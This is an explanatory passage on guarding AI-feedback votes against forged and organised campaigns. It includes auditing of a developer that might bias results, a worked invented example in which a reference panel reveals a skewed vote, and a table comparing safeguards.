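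**Rehearsed attacks.** Staff or outside testers can expand the test forgeries described earlier into a full attack through many accounts and record how long anyone takes to notice. They should also rehearse a campaign by real people, since practising only against bots teaches a team little about separating campaign votes from others. Even if the operator catches all 20 independent test attacks, the true miss rate for attacks of that kind could be as high as 14%, and real attackers may do something the testers never considered.

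After each cycle, the operator should publish how many people took part, how concentrated their contributions were, how participants differed from the affected population, and how many votes it removed. It should also publish the panel's result and response rate, and explain what it changed. It should combine very small groups so that readers can't identify anyone. Publishing exact detection thresholds would help forgers, so the operator should share those only with the auditor.

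### Checking an operator that prefers one result

Shorter answers take less computing power, so the developer of the invented assistant would save money if users chose them. The developer could bias the result without forging a vote. It might investigate campaigns only when they opposed shorter answers, or commission new panels until one favoured shorter answers. If opinion were evenly split, a single panel would have a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant majority for shorter answers, and the chance that at least one of five panels would show one is 12%.

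The developer should publish the question, the panel's size and the threshold for action before voting begins. An outside auditor can draw the panel and receive its answers directly, so the developer can't quietly abandon a panel whose result it dislikes. The auditor should also choose which decisions to examine. If the developer distorts five decisions in a year and the auditor examines a random tenth of all decisions, the auditor has a 41% chance of examining at least one of the five. Examining a quarter raises that to 76%.

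Each kind of auditor has a weakness. An internal team knows the system well but answers to the same managers as the people it checks. A commercial firm may soften its report to win the next contract, although a fixed term and the right to publish without approval would reduce that risk. Academic researchers may be more independent but have less access, as Maani and Gilmore found when the UK health department withheld the technical data behind its bot count.

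A regulator can demand access. Orrick notes that the EU's AI Office is now the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and that the new law clarifies the Office's powers to inspect companies remotely and on site. But inspectors can enforce only existing rules, and the Act has no general requirement for representative feedback.

Publishing data also lets outsiders test other ways of combining people's answers. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues released anonymised votes and their code, and OpenAI released the data from its 2025 study. Outsiders can't tell whether a company removed records before publication, but an auditor with access to the original logs can check. Ordinary thumbs ratings may come with private conversations, so the auditor may be the only outsider who should see the full data.

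### The invented vote in week 12

Suppose that 55% of the invented assistant's users want shorter answers, so the casual votes in the first week were accurate. The developer has a shorter default ready. A campaign against it then casts 10,000 votes a week, while casual voters gradually stop voting and nobody replaces them. In week 12, the channel receives 15,534 votes for shorter answers and 22,709 against, or 41% support. A reference panel of 1,000 people shows 55% support.

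The panel's standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The 14-point gap is about nine standard errors, far too large to be chance. Nonresponse could have biased the panel, but it would explain the whole gap only if supporters were about 1.8 times as likely as opponents to answer. The developer holds the change, neither releasing nor abandoning the shorter default until it knows more.

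A monthly panel would probably have revealed the problem sooner. In week 4, the channel already showed 48% support, more than four standard errors below the panel's figure. The raw counts were also a good reason to run a panel, although they don't show which side was unusual. Between the first week of the campaign and week 12, votes for shorter answers fell by 72%, but votes against fell by only 59%.

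If the 10,000 votes came from bots, a proof-of-personhood check could have stopped most of them, and account limits would have made them harder to cast. Checks on timing and IP addresses might have detected a crude program. The developer could also ask a random sample of week-12 voters to confirm their votes. Bots cast 44% of the votes against shorter answers and none of the votes for them, so many more confirmations would fail among the votes against, unless the forger also controlled the accounts' email addresses. Once the developer removes the forged votes, the channel's result is 55%, the same as the panel's.

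If the votes came from 10,000 real people, they would pass all of those checks. If the developer identified the campaign, it could count everyone else's votes separately and would find 55% support. Only the panel comparison would reveal a wrong result in both cases, though it wouldn't show the cause.

| Safeguard | Would it catch the 10,000? | Cost | Benefit | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
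| Login with a limit per account | Some bots | Loses casual voters | Makes forged votes more expensive | Forgers buy accounts |
| Proof-of-personhood check | Most bots | Excludes people who can't or won't enrol | Makes it hard for one person to pose as many | People sell or lend credentials |
| Timing and address checks | Crude bots | Flags some honest voters | Cheap to run on every vote | Forgers spread out their votes |
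| Confirming a random sample of votes | Most bots | Staff time and extra messages | Estimates how many votes are forged | The forger controls the accounts |
| Separate count for campaigns | Real people, if they can be identified | Staff time | Shows how much one campaign changes the result | Campaigners hide the link |
| Weighting by known traits | Neither, in most cases | Adds random noise | Corrects some ordinary imbalances | Campaigners have the same traits as other users |
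| Reference panel | Both | Thousands of invitations | Detects a large error whatever the cause | Non-response, or too long between panels |
| Limit on change per month | Neither, but it limits the damage | Delays good changes | Gives staff time to investigate | A persistent campaign wins month after month |
| Staged release with rollback | Neither, but it limits the damage | Staff must maintain two versions | Exposes fewer users to a mistake | A short trial misses slow harm |

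The developer can go ahead with a staged release if the votes were forged, but if they came from real people, it should read their arguments first. Suppose many are professionals who need full explanations and don't want to request them in every conversation. The developer can make answers shorter by default and add a setting that keeps them long, which gives the majority what it wants with little inconvenience to the campaigners. But if the campaigners have noticed that the shorter answers leave out warnings about medicines, the developer has to fix that before release, even though 55% of users want shorter answers.
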